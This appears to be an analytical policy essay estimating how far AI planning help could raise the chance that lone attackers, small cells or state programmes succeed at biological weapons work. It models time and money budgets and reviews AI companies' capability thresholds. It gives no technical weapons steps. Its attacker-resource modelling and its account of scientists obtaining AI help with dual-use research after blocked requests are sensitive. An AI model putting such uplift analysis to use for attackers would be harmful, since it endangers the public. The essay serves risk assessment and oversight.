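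Better feedback would make the extra hours more useful. In the earlier example, where the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, going from five attempts to nine raises the overall chance from 14% to 37%. If the attacker learns nothing from failure and the chance per attempt stays at 1%, four extra attempts raise the overall chance only from 4.9% to 8.6%. AI that both saves planning time and explains failures could therefore help much more than AI that does only one, and a trial that gave people only one kind of help would miss most of the effect.

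## How large could the effect be for a lone actor or small group?

A person working alone in spare evenings has less time and money than any other kind of attacker, so AI planning help could make the largest difference for them. The best figures on how long such attackers prepare and how much they spend come from studies of terrorism in general. Most attacks in those studies were conventional, such as shootings and bombings, and needed far less technical work than a biological or chemical attack would.

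### How long lone attackers prepare

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 lone attackers in Europe and North America, chosen because their cases had unusually detailed records. About 74% carried out an attack, though some attacks failed. The authorities arrested the remaining attackers at an advanced stage. Firearms were the most common choice of weapon (62%), and 44% tried to make explosives.

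On average, most of the activities leading up to an attack began months or years beforehand. The researchers call these timings only "suggestive" because their sources often gave approximate dates. The sample also leaves out anyone who lost interest early, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would persist with a long project.

Many of these people began collecting the means for an attack before they chose a target. Only 13% looked for money beyond their existing income, although the records didn't cover this for another 29%. Most also worked without practical help, though 16% had some help with planning and 29% with preparation.

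### What small cells spend

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, estimated the cost of plots by forty cells in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Half the plots cost between $1,000 and $10,000, seven cost less than $1,000, and only three cost more than $20,000. The estimates leave out food and housing, and for plots that police stopped, they cover only spending up to that point.

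About half of the cells paid for everything themselves, mostly from wages and savings. None of these is known to have spent more than $20,000, which is near the bottom of the $10,000 to $1 million range that Righetti assumes for a biological attack by up to five people. The cells may not have needed more, but in almost a third of the cases there were signs that the cell or its members were short of money, even though the plots were cheap.

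One of the cells is a rare case in which both the time and the money are known. Two men living in Scotland, a junior doctor and an engineer, attempted bombings in London and Glasgow in June 2007. The first known sign of planning dates from late February, and spending began in late April, about two months before the attacks. They spent roughly £7,000 to £8,000, mostly on rent and vehicles. They had about £12,000 available from April to June, including £1,300 from an acquaintance whom a court later acquitted of any part in the plot. Even with a doctor's salary, they spent around 60% of their available money on the plot.

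Oftedal also describes a small version of the reallocation argument. Many cell members lived with family or in an accomplice's flat, and Oftedal counts this as support for the plot because free housing "frees up money" for other things. As in the Supreme Court case, this shift of resources is plausible, but nobody measured it.

### From conventional attacks to laboratory work

A laboratory project would probably take more time and money than these plots did. Most lone attackers choose simple methods, partly because they lack the resources or skill for anything else. The few who would attempt laboratory work are probably unusually patient or well funded, so the typical case in either study probably understates their resources.

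Neither study measures the planning share s. Schuurman and colleagues use "planning" mainly for choosing a target, and count buying and building as preparation, so their categories don't match the division between planning and laboratory work. In the London and Glasgow plot, about half of the known four months passed before spending began. That would put s at around one half if the men did all their planning in those months, but they kept buying things until the day before the first attack.

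For a shooting, the planning share s could be close to 1, because there is almost nothing to make. A laboratory project requires more reading but also adds a long production stage, so s will be smaller unless reading grows as much as the hands-on work. Conventional attacks are therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on s for laboratory projects than for estimating it.

The Active Site trial suggests a tighter limit on the planning share. A person who spent 70% of 500 hours on planning would have 150 left for the laboratory. Participants in the trial had 156 hours for reading and laboratory work together, and hardly any completed all three core tasks. A planning share of 0.7 or more is possible, but it would leave so little laboratory time that even a large multiplier would rarely produce a success. For people with some prospect of succeeding, a plausible range is about 0.1 to 0.6.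 The low end fits a specialist who already knows most of what there is to read.

Planning takes a much smaller share of an attacker's money than of their time, probably less than a tenth of the budget. Reading is nearly free, and the largest costs in the London and Glasgow plot were for physical things.

### A year of spare evenings

In a hypothetical case, a person with a job can spare ten hours a week for fifty weeks, or 500 hours. Without AI, planning takes 40% of that time (s = 0.4), or 200 hours, which leaves 300 for the laboratory. AI halves the planning time (r = 0.5), which frees 100 hours. The person spends 60 of those hours in the laboratory (m = 0.6) and 40 on other things. Laboratory time rises from 300 hours to 360, so g is 1.2.

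The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning share (s) | 0.2 | 30 hours moved, g = 1.08 | 0.6 | 90 hours moved, g = 1.45 |
| Saving rate (r) | 0.2 | 24 hours moved, g = 1.08 | 0.7 | 84 hours moved, g = 1.28 |
| Transfer rate (m) | 0.2 | 20 hours moved, g = 1.07 | 0.9 | 90 hours moved, g = 1.30 |
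| Total spare hours | 250 | 30 hours moved, g = 1.20 | 1,000 | 120 hours moved, g = 1.20 |

The planning share, s, has the largest effect on the gain in laboratory time. Raising s to 0.6 and raising m to 0.9 each move 90 hours to the laboratory, but the percentage gain is larger with the higher planning share because those hours are added to 200 hours of laboratory work instead of 300. Raising r or m by 10% increases the gain from 20% to 22%, while raising s by 10% increases it to almost 24%.

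The multiplier g is 1.01 when all three inputs are at their low values and 1.95 when all three are at their high values. A person with a high multiplier can still have little time for laboratory work. The person whose planning share is 0.6 has 290 laboratory hours with AI's help, fewer than the person in the main example had without it.

If 300 hours is enough for five attempts, 360 hours is enough for six. In the earlier bad-luck case, the extra attempt raises the overall chance of success from 9.6% to 11.4%, or by about a fifth. In the inability case, the chance rises only from 9.2% to 9.5%. In the example where people improve with practice, it rises from 14% to 19%, or by more than a third.

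### Why the effect could be larger

The total number of spare hours makes no difference to g, but g counts every laboratory hour as equally useful. Suppose instead that the first 100 laboratory hours go on setting up and learning basic techniques, and only later hours can be spent on real attempts. Someone with 500 spare hours then goes from 200 useful laboratory hours to 260, an increase of 30%. Someone with 250 spare hours goes from 50 to 80, an increase of 60%, while someone with 1,000 gains 24%. Setup time therefore makes the effect larger for everyone, and much larger for people who are short of time.

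A lone actor also can't easily hand the planning to anyone else. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a human adviser, unlike a manual, can adapt to a plotter's questions, but that every conversation risks exposing the plot. Plotters who won't take that risk do all the planning themselves, and AI may be the first help they are willing to use.

A long planning stage may also discourage people. At ten hours a week, 200 hours of planning takes twenty weeks, and AI cuts that to ten. If 2% of people gave up in each week of planning, the share who reached the laboratory would rise from 67% to 82%. That gain is about as large as the gain in laboratory time. Much of it would disappear if people were just as likely to give up during the extra weeks of laboratory work, so the gain depends on whether reading is more discouraging than failed experiments. Beginners may well find failed experiments more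 discouraging.

AI might also affect whether a person tries at all. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people can't sustain the motivation for an attack unless they think they can carry it out, and suggest that some lone attackers fit their intentions to their abilities. A person who expects to spend five months reading before touching any equipment may never start. AI could lead that person to make an attempt by making the project look manageable, even if it isn't.

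A person of modest means may have slightly less than the minimum a laboratory project costs, in which case a small saving could make the project possible. Some plotters in Oftedal's cases were short of money even for inexpensive attacks.

### Why it could be smaller

AI saves little cash directly. If a person has $10,000 and would spend a tenth of it on planning, a 45% cut in planning costs saves $450, so the multiplier for money is at most 1.05. For a person with no time or money to spare, the smaller multiplier sets the limit, and most of the 60 extra hours are useless. The saving would make a project affordable only for people whose budgets were short of the minimum by $450 or less.

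A wage earner can get around this by working the spare hours for pay. Sixty hours at $20 an hour would bring in $1,200 before tax, more than twice the direct saving, but those hours can't then go to the laboratory. So a shortage of money lowers the effect for a person who is also short of time, though by less than it would appear from the cash figures.

A bigger budget doesn't always improve an attacker's chance of success, either. Among Oftedal's cells, 53% of those that paid for everything themselves carried out their plots, compared with 21% of those that received outside support. The money itself may not have harmed the supported cells, because they tended to be larger and to plan more complicated attacks, and their links to known terrorists probably made them easier to find. But the study suggests that some cells raised their ambitions to match their funding, and a lone actor who saved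 time could likewise attempt something more ambitious.

Ability is a more serious limit. If Righetti's estimates are right, most people without scientific training would waste extra evenings unless they learned from the practice. The history of published instructions also suggests that planning isn't the main obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues note that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They also found that several plotters in 2025 used AI for planning, but found little evidence that it improved the results. Those plots were conventional and probably involved little laboratory work on which the plotters could have spent any time they saved.

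Many projects end for reasons unrelated to laboratory time. Of the 55 lone attackers, 49% had some contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, though often over unrelated matters, and 27% were already under suspicion of terrorism. More laboratory time doesn't help an attacker whom the police would arrest before any attempt could succeed. It could even make discovery more likely, since most lone attackers prepare at or near home, where other people may notice.

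Stopping early doesn't always reduce the effect, though. Suppose the person in the main example has to stop after 300 hours instead of 500. Without AI, planning would take 200 hours and leave 100 for the laboratory. With AI, the laboratory would get 160 hours, so g is 1.6. Interruptions make success less likely, but they make faster planning more valuable to anyone who could still succeed in the time available.

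### Novice, trained scientist and small group

The table gives a range for each actor, with a working value in brackets. The last column is the relative rise in the chance of success, so a 5% rise would increase a 10% chance to 10.5%. It leaves out people who would not have tried without AI or could not have afforded to.

| Actor | s | r | m | g | Rise in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
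| Solitary novice | 0.3–0.6 (0.5) | 0.2–0.7 (0.5) | 0.2–0.7 (0.4) | 1.02–1.7 (1.2) | 0–20% (3%) |
| Solitary trained scientist | 0.1–0.3 (0.2) | 0–0.5 (0.3) | 0.5–0.9 (0.7) | 1.0–1.2 (1.05) | 0–35% (5%) |
| Group of three to five | 0.1–0.4 (0.2) | 0.2–0.7 (0.5) | 0–0.6 (0.3) | 1.0–1.3 (1.04) | 0–50% (5%) |

A novice has the most to read and so gains the most laboratory time. The transfer rate is lower than in the main example because beginners have less reason to expect trouble in the laboratory. The working value of 3% assumes that most novices fail because they lack the ability, which fits Righetti's estimates and the differences in skill among the Active Site participants. If bad luck were the main cause, the same g of 1.2 would raise the chance of success by nearly 20%. Practice helped novices with the simpler tasks in the Active Site trial, so the true figure may be above 3%.

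The evidence is thinner for the trained scientist. None of the studies of attackers reports hours or budgets for such a person, so all three inputs are assumptions. The planning share is low because the scientist already knows much of the material. The saving rate is low because AI slowed experienced programmers in METR's first trial, although Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain speed and breadth. A scientist should know how often laboratory work fails, and so should be more willing than a novice to spend the saved time on it. The top of the range applies to someone who is still improving with every attempt.

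The scientist gains less laboratory time than the novice but is much more likely to succeed to begin with. Suppose everyone capable of the laboratory work has a 30% chance of success. Righetti estimates that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are capable, so their average chance is 6%, and a 5% increase adds 0.3 percentage points. He thinks about 0.1% of people without scientific training are capable, so their average chance is 0.03%, and a 20% increase adds 0.006 points. The gain per person is fifty times larger for scientists. But novices outnumber scientists by much more than fifty to one, so the total gain could still be larger for novices if both groups were equally likely to try.

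People with some university training in biology fall between the two. Chan and colleagues think this group may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because its members can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also still have a lot to read, so their relative gain in laboratory time could be as large as a novice's, and they are more likely to be able to use that time.

For a group, the effect depends mainly on who does the planning. Four people with 500 spare hours each have 2,000 hours, but they need to plan the project only once. If planning takes 200 hours, s is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and g is only 1.03 with r and m as in the main example. By sharing the work, the group already gets most of the laboratory time that AI would free for a lone actor.

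That calculation assumes that everyone in the group can do laboratory work. If only one member can, and the others do the planning, AI saves only the planners' time and g stays at 1. If the same member also has to plan because nobody else understands the subject, g returns to 1.2, as for the lone actor in the main example. The group's widest range, up to a 50% rise in the chance of success, allows for a skilled member who does most of the planning and learns quickly from each failure. In the London and Glasgow plot, the doctor made most of the purchases, and the engineer used the doctor's bank card for the few he made. Such records show who paid, but not how many hours each person spent on each task, so the evidence for this range is weaker than the evidence on what small groups can afford.

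## How large could the effect be for a well-funded programme?

A small saving on planning changes little for a well-funded programme, because it can usually pay for more laboratory work with or without AI. If AI saves a government sixty hours of planning, the government saves about a week and a half of one employee's pay. The same saving matters more to a lone actor, who could hardly have bought that time.

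### Why more of a plentiful resource adds little

In the earlier bad-luck case, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. An actor with enough time and money for five attempts has a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 4% more laboratory work raises that to 10.0%. A programme that can pay for 200 attempts already has a 98.2% chance, and 4% more work raises it only to 98.5%.

Well-funded programmes have often failed, though. If bad luck were the only obstacle, 200 failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so a programme that keeps failing probably has some other problem that more attempts of the same kind won't fix. The extra 4% adds almost nothing in either case.

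Large organisations also do several jobs at once. A lone telescope builder has to stop reading to work on the mirror, but an observatory can have one team design the mount while another polishes the mirror. If planning takes 24 months, and the 48 months of polishing can begin once half the plans are ready, the telescope is finished after 60 months. If AI halves the planning time, polishing starts in month 6 instead of month 12, and the telescope is finished after 54 months, though the polishers still do 48 months of work. If the two teams worked one after the other, AI would save a year.

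As with a lone actor, AI planning increases the effort a well-funded programme puts into laboratory work only if the programme has a fixed end date. A war can set one, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about sixty years.

Faster planning could still help a long programme with many rounds of design and testing. If each round takes three months of planning and nine of laboratory work, halving the planning time raises the number of rounds in 20 years from 20 to about 23. A well-staffed organisation would gain less, because it can start planning the next round while the current one is running. But it can't plan everything in advance, since the next design partly depends on the latest results.

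### The Manhattan Project's accounts

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a useful illustration because its costs are public. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1,889.6 million up to the end of 1945. Of that, $74.1 million (3.9%) went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and $1,578.5 million (84%) went to the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

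If AI had done all of Los Alamos's work at no cost, the rest of the project could have had 4.1% more money. (In the formula, s is 0.039 and both r and m are 1, so g is 1.04.) If the two production sites had received the whole saving, they would have had 4.7% more.

Even that estimate is generous, because AI would have saved little on construction and large purchases. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, divides the same costs into day-to-day operations and "plant", which he takes to mean mainly those two items. Plant made up half of Los Alamos's spending. If AI had halved the rest, it would have freed about $18 million, or 1% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

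However, Los Alamos did not do all the planning. The accounts list another $69.7 million for research and development and $26.9 million for a research laboratory at Oak Ridge. Adding both raises the planning share to 9% and the ceiling on g to 1.10. The cost of the plants also includes some design work, while some of Los Alamos's own work was hands-on. The accounts therefore give only a rough idea of the planning share, but it was clearly small.

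The project's managers also spent money to avoid choosing between plans. They built three plants that enriched uranium by different methods, which together took 53% of the budget, and a back-up set of plants that they hardly used during the war. A poorer project would have had to work out the best method first, so good planning would have helped it more.

The Manhattan Project put speed ahead of output. Wellerstein recounts that after the first test explosion, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the material in one bomb to make several. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because it would cause a delay. A programme with those priorities would probably have used any time AI saved to finish sooner.

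But a budget share doesn't show how much the project depended on its scientists. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without them, or by them alone. If the plants had been waiting for a few physicists to make decisions, an extra hour of those physicists' time would have been worth far more than its cost.

Nuclear programmes are also only a loose guide to biological ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main barrier to nuclear weapons is producing fissile material, which takes enormous plants, while the main barrier to biological weapons is expertise. A biological programme would probably spend a larger share of its budget on scientists and a smaller share on construction than a nuclear one.

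### Aum Shinrikyo

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million on biological weapons over six years, a small part of the $1 billion fortune that Olvera mentions. If planning took a tenth of that spending and AI had halved the planning cost, the cult would have saved $500,000, or 0.05% of its reported wealth, which is probably too little to have mattered.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study for the Center for a New American Security on what held the cult back. The researchers interviewed key members, some on death row. Bleek summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and notes that he worked on the early stages of the study.

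The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but roughly a dozen people in the leader's inner circle personally carried out its crimes. Some other members helped, often without knowing what they were helping with. The head of the biological work had studied for a PhD in a related field but lacked tacit knowledge of the work he was attempting.

Aum therefore had far more money than a lone actor but was similarly short of capable people's time. The inner circle was also working on assassinations, chemical weapons, arms purchases and some ideas from science fiction. An AI system that took over their reading and ordering might have freed much of their time.

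The cult's history suggests that little of this time would have gone into careful laboratory work. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992, apparently on the leader's whim. In 1993 it began large-scale production without evidence that the preceding step had worked. It had been working for several years by then, so it probably did not skip this check for lack of time. Bleek writes that short attention spans and too little regard for technical difficulties hurt both its procurement and its biological work.

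The cult might have put any time it saved on biological work into its chemical programme, which it ran at the same time and eventually relied on. The chemical programme killed people, most notoriously in the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. So m could have been close to zero for the biological project even if the saved time made the cult as a whole more dangerous.

Bleek warns against generalising from Aum, which was a very strange group. He thinks it failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, and that a future group might be less inept. But he also thinks that even if Aum had overcome the first obstacle, it would probably have failed at one of several others, so a little extra time would have been unlikely to change the outcome.

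### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

States have had more money and more scientists than Aum, but they too achieved less than their spending would suggest. The table gives Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures. The sums come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons, but the new generation it wanted never got beyond exploratory work |
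| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that largely failed to meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Assassination weapons only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States in total, and about twenty-two times as much per year. It achieved more but still fell far short of its aims. Saving a few per cent on planning would hardly have changed that.

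Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the way these programmes were run. Soviet officials kept the parts of their programme separate to protect its secrecy, so scientists at one site couldn't learn from those at another. Soviet, Iraqi and Aum leaders punished failure, and some staff responded by faking results. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) largely accept this explanation in their reviews of her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, notes that the Iraqi regime pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists.

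Saving time on planning does not fix these problems. If a technician invents a result to avoid punishment, colleagues will spend their extra laboratory time building on it.

AI might make secrecy less of a hindrance, because a scientist who isn't allowed to consult a colleague at another site could ask an AI instead. The benefit would be better advice rather than time freed for laboratory work. Asking the AI could also expose the programme if a foreign company owned it.

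Hymans raises two objections that affect how far we can rely on this history. The first is that the book never defines success. The second is that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't seem to count the programme as having a working weapon of that kind then. Soviet money may therefore have bought more destructive power than the table suggests, even though the results disappointed the military.

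He also asks how such a badly managed programme achieved anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while the Iraqi programme, with a hundred or so people, was too small for anyone to do the same. In both explanations, skilled scientists and conditions in which they could work mattered more than money.

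### Scarce specialists

The best argument that AI planning help could matter to a rich programme is that experienced staff are scarce. A state can buy equipment and hire technicians, but it can't quickly hire people who have already done the work it needs, and secrecy makes it harder to recruit the few who exist. If AI takes over some of these people's reading, writing and ordering, the programme gets more of their time for laboratory work, which it can't easily buy.

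If ten specialists each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 40% of that time on planning and paperwork, they have 12,000 hours left for laboratory work. If AI halves the time spent on planning and paperwork, and 70% of the saved time goes to the laboratory, their laboratory time rises to 14,800 hours, so g is 1.23. Without AI, the programme would need more than two extra specialists to get the same laboratory time.

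The gain would be larger if other staff were waiting for the specialists. When five technicians are waiting for an expert to examine a failed experiment, an extra hour of the expert's time can free five hours of theirs. If the technicians already have enough guidance, the extra hour adds much less.

Critics of the Active Site trial have argued that AI helps experts sooner than novices, and that this help matters more. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they can benefit from a model that would mislead a beginner. They may have been using AI for years by the time a trial shows novices succeeding with it. The critics add that past attackers, including some of Aum's members, were often not novices.

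A common reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, that would be about 300 of 300 million Americans, but on average only 0.2 of 200,000 people with biology PhDs. This is a reasonable point about people acting alone, but it doesn't apply to a state, which can recruit scientists who have no wish to kill anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

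Expert opinion is divided. Chan and colleagues think even modest help could matter for a well-staffed state. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security specialists. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. But they saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey records opinions about AI's overall effect, so it doesn't show how much the time of a weapons programme's specialists is worth.

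Anthropic says its safeguards on 2025 models mainly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because those models were too weak to help sophisticated users much. It can no longer rule out substantial help to such users, and the safeguards on its newest models restrict a much wider range of biological research. The company also has a separate risk threshold for teams with expert backing.

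The argument has two weak points. First, experts may save less time than they think, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, although the biologists who tested Claude Mythos Preview generally thought it saved them meaningful time. Second, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, much of the knowledge in a large project belongs to the team rather than to any one person. Giving each specialist a few more hours a week therefore doesn't help much if they still can't talk to one another.

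### The September 2026 cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of working scientists using Claude for biological research that could also have supported weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The table leaves out the research topics.

| Case | What the scientists wanted from Claude | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application, and later editing | It blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
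| 2 | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Thousands of messages over several weeks, with limited uplift from its weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application | Claude drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | A research database and design software | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| 5 | Computer-based design and quarterly progress reports | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

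Nearly all of this is planning, analysis or paperwork, so the cases show that trained scientists hand such tasks to AI. The time saved is clearest in the third case. If the scientist would have needed 80 hours to write the application, AI cut the drafting time by almost 99%, not counting any time the scientist then spent checking it.

Writing a grant application faster doesn't necessarily lead to more laboratory work. The scientist may use the time saved to write another application. If many scientists do the same, a funder with a fixed budget receives more applications but supports no more research.

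Anthropic could see what the scientists asked Claude, but not what they did in the laboratory with the time they saved. It describes the help in the second case as primarily clerical. A state can hire clerks cheaply, but specialists who do their own clerical work lose hours that the programme can't easily replace. The cases don't show whether Claude did work that a clerk or a specialist would otherwise have done.

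The cases also don't show how common such use is, since Anthropic chose notable ones rather than typical ones. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outside experts disagree about what the cases mean. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He said scientists might hide their use of Claude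 because the work is secret, or simply because they want the best tools for their careers.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Anthropic itself says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse.

The same report has clearer examples of AI replacing staff in conventional weapons work. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau automated work that a clerk would otherwise have done.

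AI planning help would save a rich organisation in an open labour market only a few salaries. But if sanctions, isolation or secrecy prevent the organisation from hiring, AI relieves a real shortage of staff. In Yemen, a test firing appears to have failed despite AI help, and the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

### Money, time or specialists?

The next table gives rough estimates for a well-funded biological or chemical programme, with working values in brackets. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has published the working hours of specialists in such a programme.

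| Resource | s | r | m | g | Rise in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.02–0.1 (0.04) | 0–0.7 (0.5) | 0–1 (0.5) | 1.0–1.08 (1.01) | Under 1% |
| Specialists' hours | 0.2–0.5 (0.35) | 0–0.5 (0.3) | 0.2–0.8 (0.5) | 1.0–1.4 (1.08) | 0–40% (4%) |

The working value of 4% assumes that extra specialist hours raise the chance of success proportionally in about half of such programmes and make no difference in the rest, which fail because of bad management, secrecy or missing skills. The history of state programmes suggests that fewer than half may benefit.

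Saving money would have almost no effect. Saving calendar time would mostly let the programme finish sooner, which matters if a war or an inspection is approaching but otherwise adds little laboratory work. Only saving specialists' time could have a sizeable effect, and that would require a programme whose few experts do much of their own planning and whose leaders let them use the saved time well. A patient, competently run version of Aum would fit that description better than the Soviet programme did.

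Even a small relative gain could matter for a well-funded programme because its chance of success may already be substantial. If that chance were 30%, a 4% relative increase would add 1.2 percentage points, four times the gain estimated earlier for a trained scientist working alone.

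## Do current evaluations count this effect, and how could a study measure it?

No published evaluation was designed to measure the reallocation effect. Most evaluations test one stage at a time and give all participants the same hours for it. Without a direct measurement, the working estimates rest largely on judgement. They are 5% or less for novices, scientists, small groups and well-funded programmes.

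### Why a study of one stage misses it

In the earlier example of the person with 500 spare hours, AI halved the 200 hours of planning, which raised laboratory time from 300 hours to 360.

In a planning study, all participants get 200 hours to write plans, which are then graded. If AI makes plans quicker to write but no better, both groups get the same grades and the study finds no effect. In a laboratory study, all participants get a finished plan and 300 hours at the bench. If AI is useless at the bench, this study also finds no effect. Both results are correct for what the studies test, but neither study measures the planning time AI saves, which in this example would give an attacker 20% more time in the laboratory.

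RAND's exercise and Anthropic's 16-hour protocol trial were both planning studies. Participants who finished early could use the spare time only to improve their plans, so some of the gain in quality may have come from time saved.

A planning study could instead measure how long people take to write a plan that meets a fixed standard, and a laboratory study could give some people more hours than others. But neither could measure the transfer rate m, because m depends on how people divide their resources between the two stages, and participants can't do that in a study of only one stage.

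### Risk models that multiply stages

A simple risk model multiplies the chance of producing a workable plan by the chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If the first is 90% and the second is 9.6%, as in the earlier bad-luck case with five attempts, the result is 8.6%. AI that only makes planning faster doesn't change the 90%, so an analyst who also keeps the 9.6% gets 8.6% again. But the 60 extra hours allow a sixth attempt, which raises the chance of laboratory success to 11.4% and the result to 10.3%.

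There is nothing wrong with multiplying. The mistake is to treat the laboratory figure as fixed when it depends on the time the actor has left. A better model would be

P = P(plan) × L(T − t − u)

where T is the actor's total time, t is the time planning takes, u is any time the actor spends on other things, and L(h) is the chance of success with h hours in the laboratory. AI lowers t, and L rises unless u absorbs the whole saving. Money needs the same treatment, and so does the chance of avoiding arrest, which depends on how long each stage lasts.

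In Righetti's model, saved time changes the result only if someone re-estimates the share of people who could do the laboratory work for people who have AI. An expert might include the effect of saved time in the new estimate without mentioning it, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

Kempkey and colleagues use a single success rate for the whole attack. That rate should include anything that makes success more likely, including the reallocation effect, but their model doesn't show whether their estimate includes it. They also judge the direction of a change rather than its size, so a success rate that is "highly likely" to rise might rise only slightly.

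They don't model how routes to terrorism interact, and they warn that this understates the total where the routes reinforce one another. Besides AI-assisted planning, they consider practical skills that people bring back from conflict zones. Time saved on planning would be more useful to someone with relevant hands-on skills, and a model that treats the two routes separately would leave that out.

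In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) borrow an insurance model that covers only how often disasters happen and how large the losses are. Time savings could make disasters more frequent, but the model can't show how because it doesn't divide an attack into stages. They also propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probabilities and losses. This could capture the effect if the scenarios included the attacker's weekly hours and bank balance. They also ask whether the same teams in the RAND exercise would later have settled on a deadlier weapon. An exercise that ends with a written plan can't show this.

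### What the companies' thresholds count

AI companies publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers help for people with basic technical training. Anthropic also has a higher threshold for novel weapons.

In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic takes a median expert grade of 2 out of 4, which covers saving meaningful time, as a sign that a model has reached the lower threshold. The sign for the higher threshold is a grade of 4, for rare, crucial insights that few experts could provide, from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. A model that halved every expert's planning time but told them nothing new wouldn't meet the higher threshold.

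In the opening of the card's chemical and biological section, Anthropic rejects the "general productivity" reading of its higher threshold. It intended the threshold to mark a major step change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert. It accepts that a model at the lower threshold may also speed up a capable team's work on novel weapons, but argues that the higher threshold would be meaningless if that were enough to cross it.

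Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. The policy describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would have to let this team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

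This wording seems to exclude speed alone, though this is less clear for a programme that already has specialists. In the earlier example of ten specialists, AI freed as much laboratory time as hiring more than two additional specialists would have. That replaces some recruitment, but only by adding hours, because the team already had the expertise.

The same policy has a separate threshold for speed, which covers AI that could "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Weapons development is one of the fields it lists, but for now Anthropic evaluates this threshold only for AI research. The policy also notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Similarly, extra laboratory hours don't necessarily produce a proportional gain in progress.

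OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" enabling them to create known threats. Its "Critical" threshold covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. Both thresholds concern what people or models become able to do, not how fast they do it.

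Speed and cost appear in other parts of the framework, but not in the biological and chemical thresholds. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk closely is that the outcome was not already possible at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost. OpenAI is also still researching a nuclear category, which includes models that "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat.

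*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the High threshold doesn't clearly specify which capability it covers. "Enables" could mean that a few more novices in every ten thousand succeed, or that most novices do. A reallocation effect of a few per cent could count only under the first reading.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale, however that harm comes about. Time freed for laboratory work would therefore count if it added enough expected harm. But Google tests for specific threats and scenarios, so its tests would detect time savings only if a scenario included them. The threshold also excludes well-funded programmes, where specialists' time may matter most.

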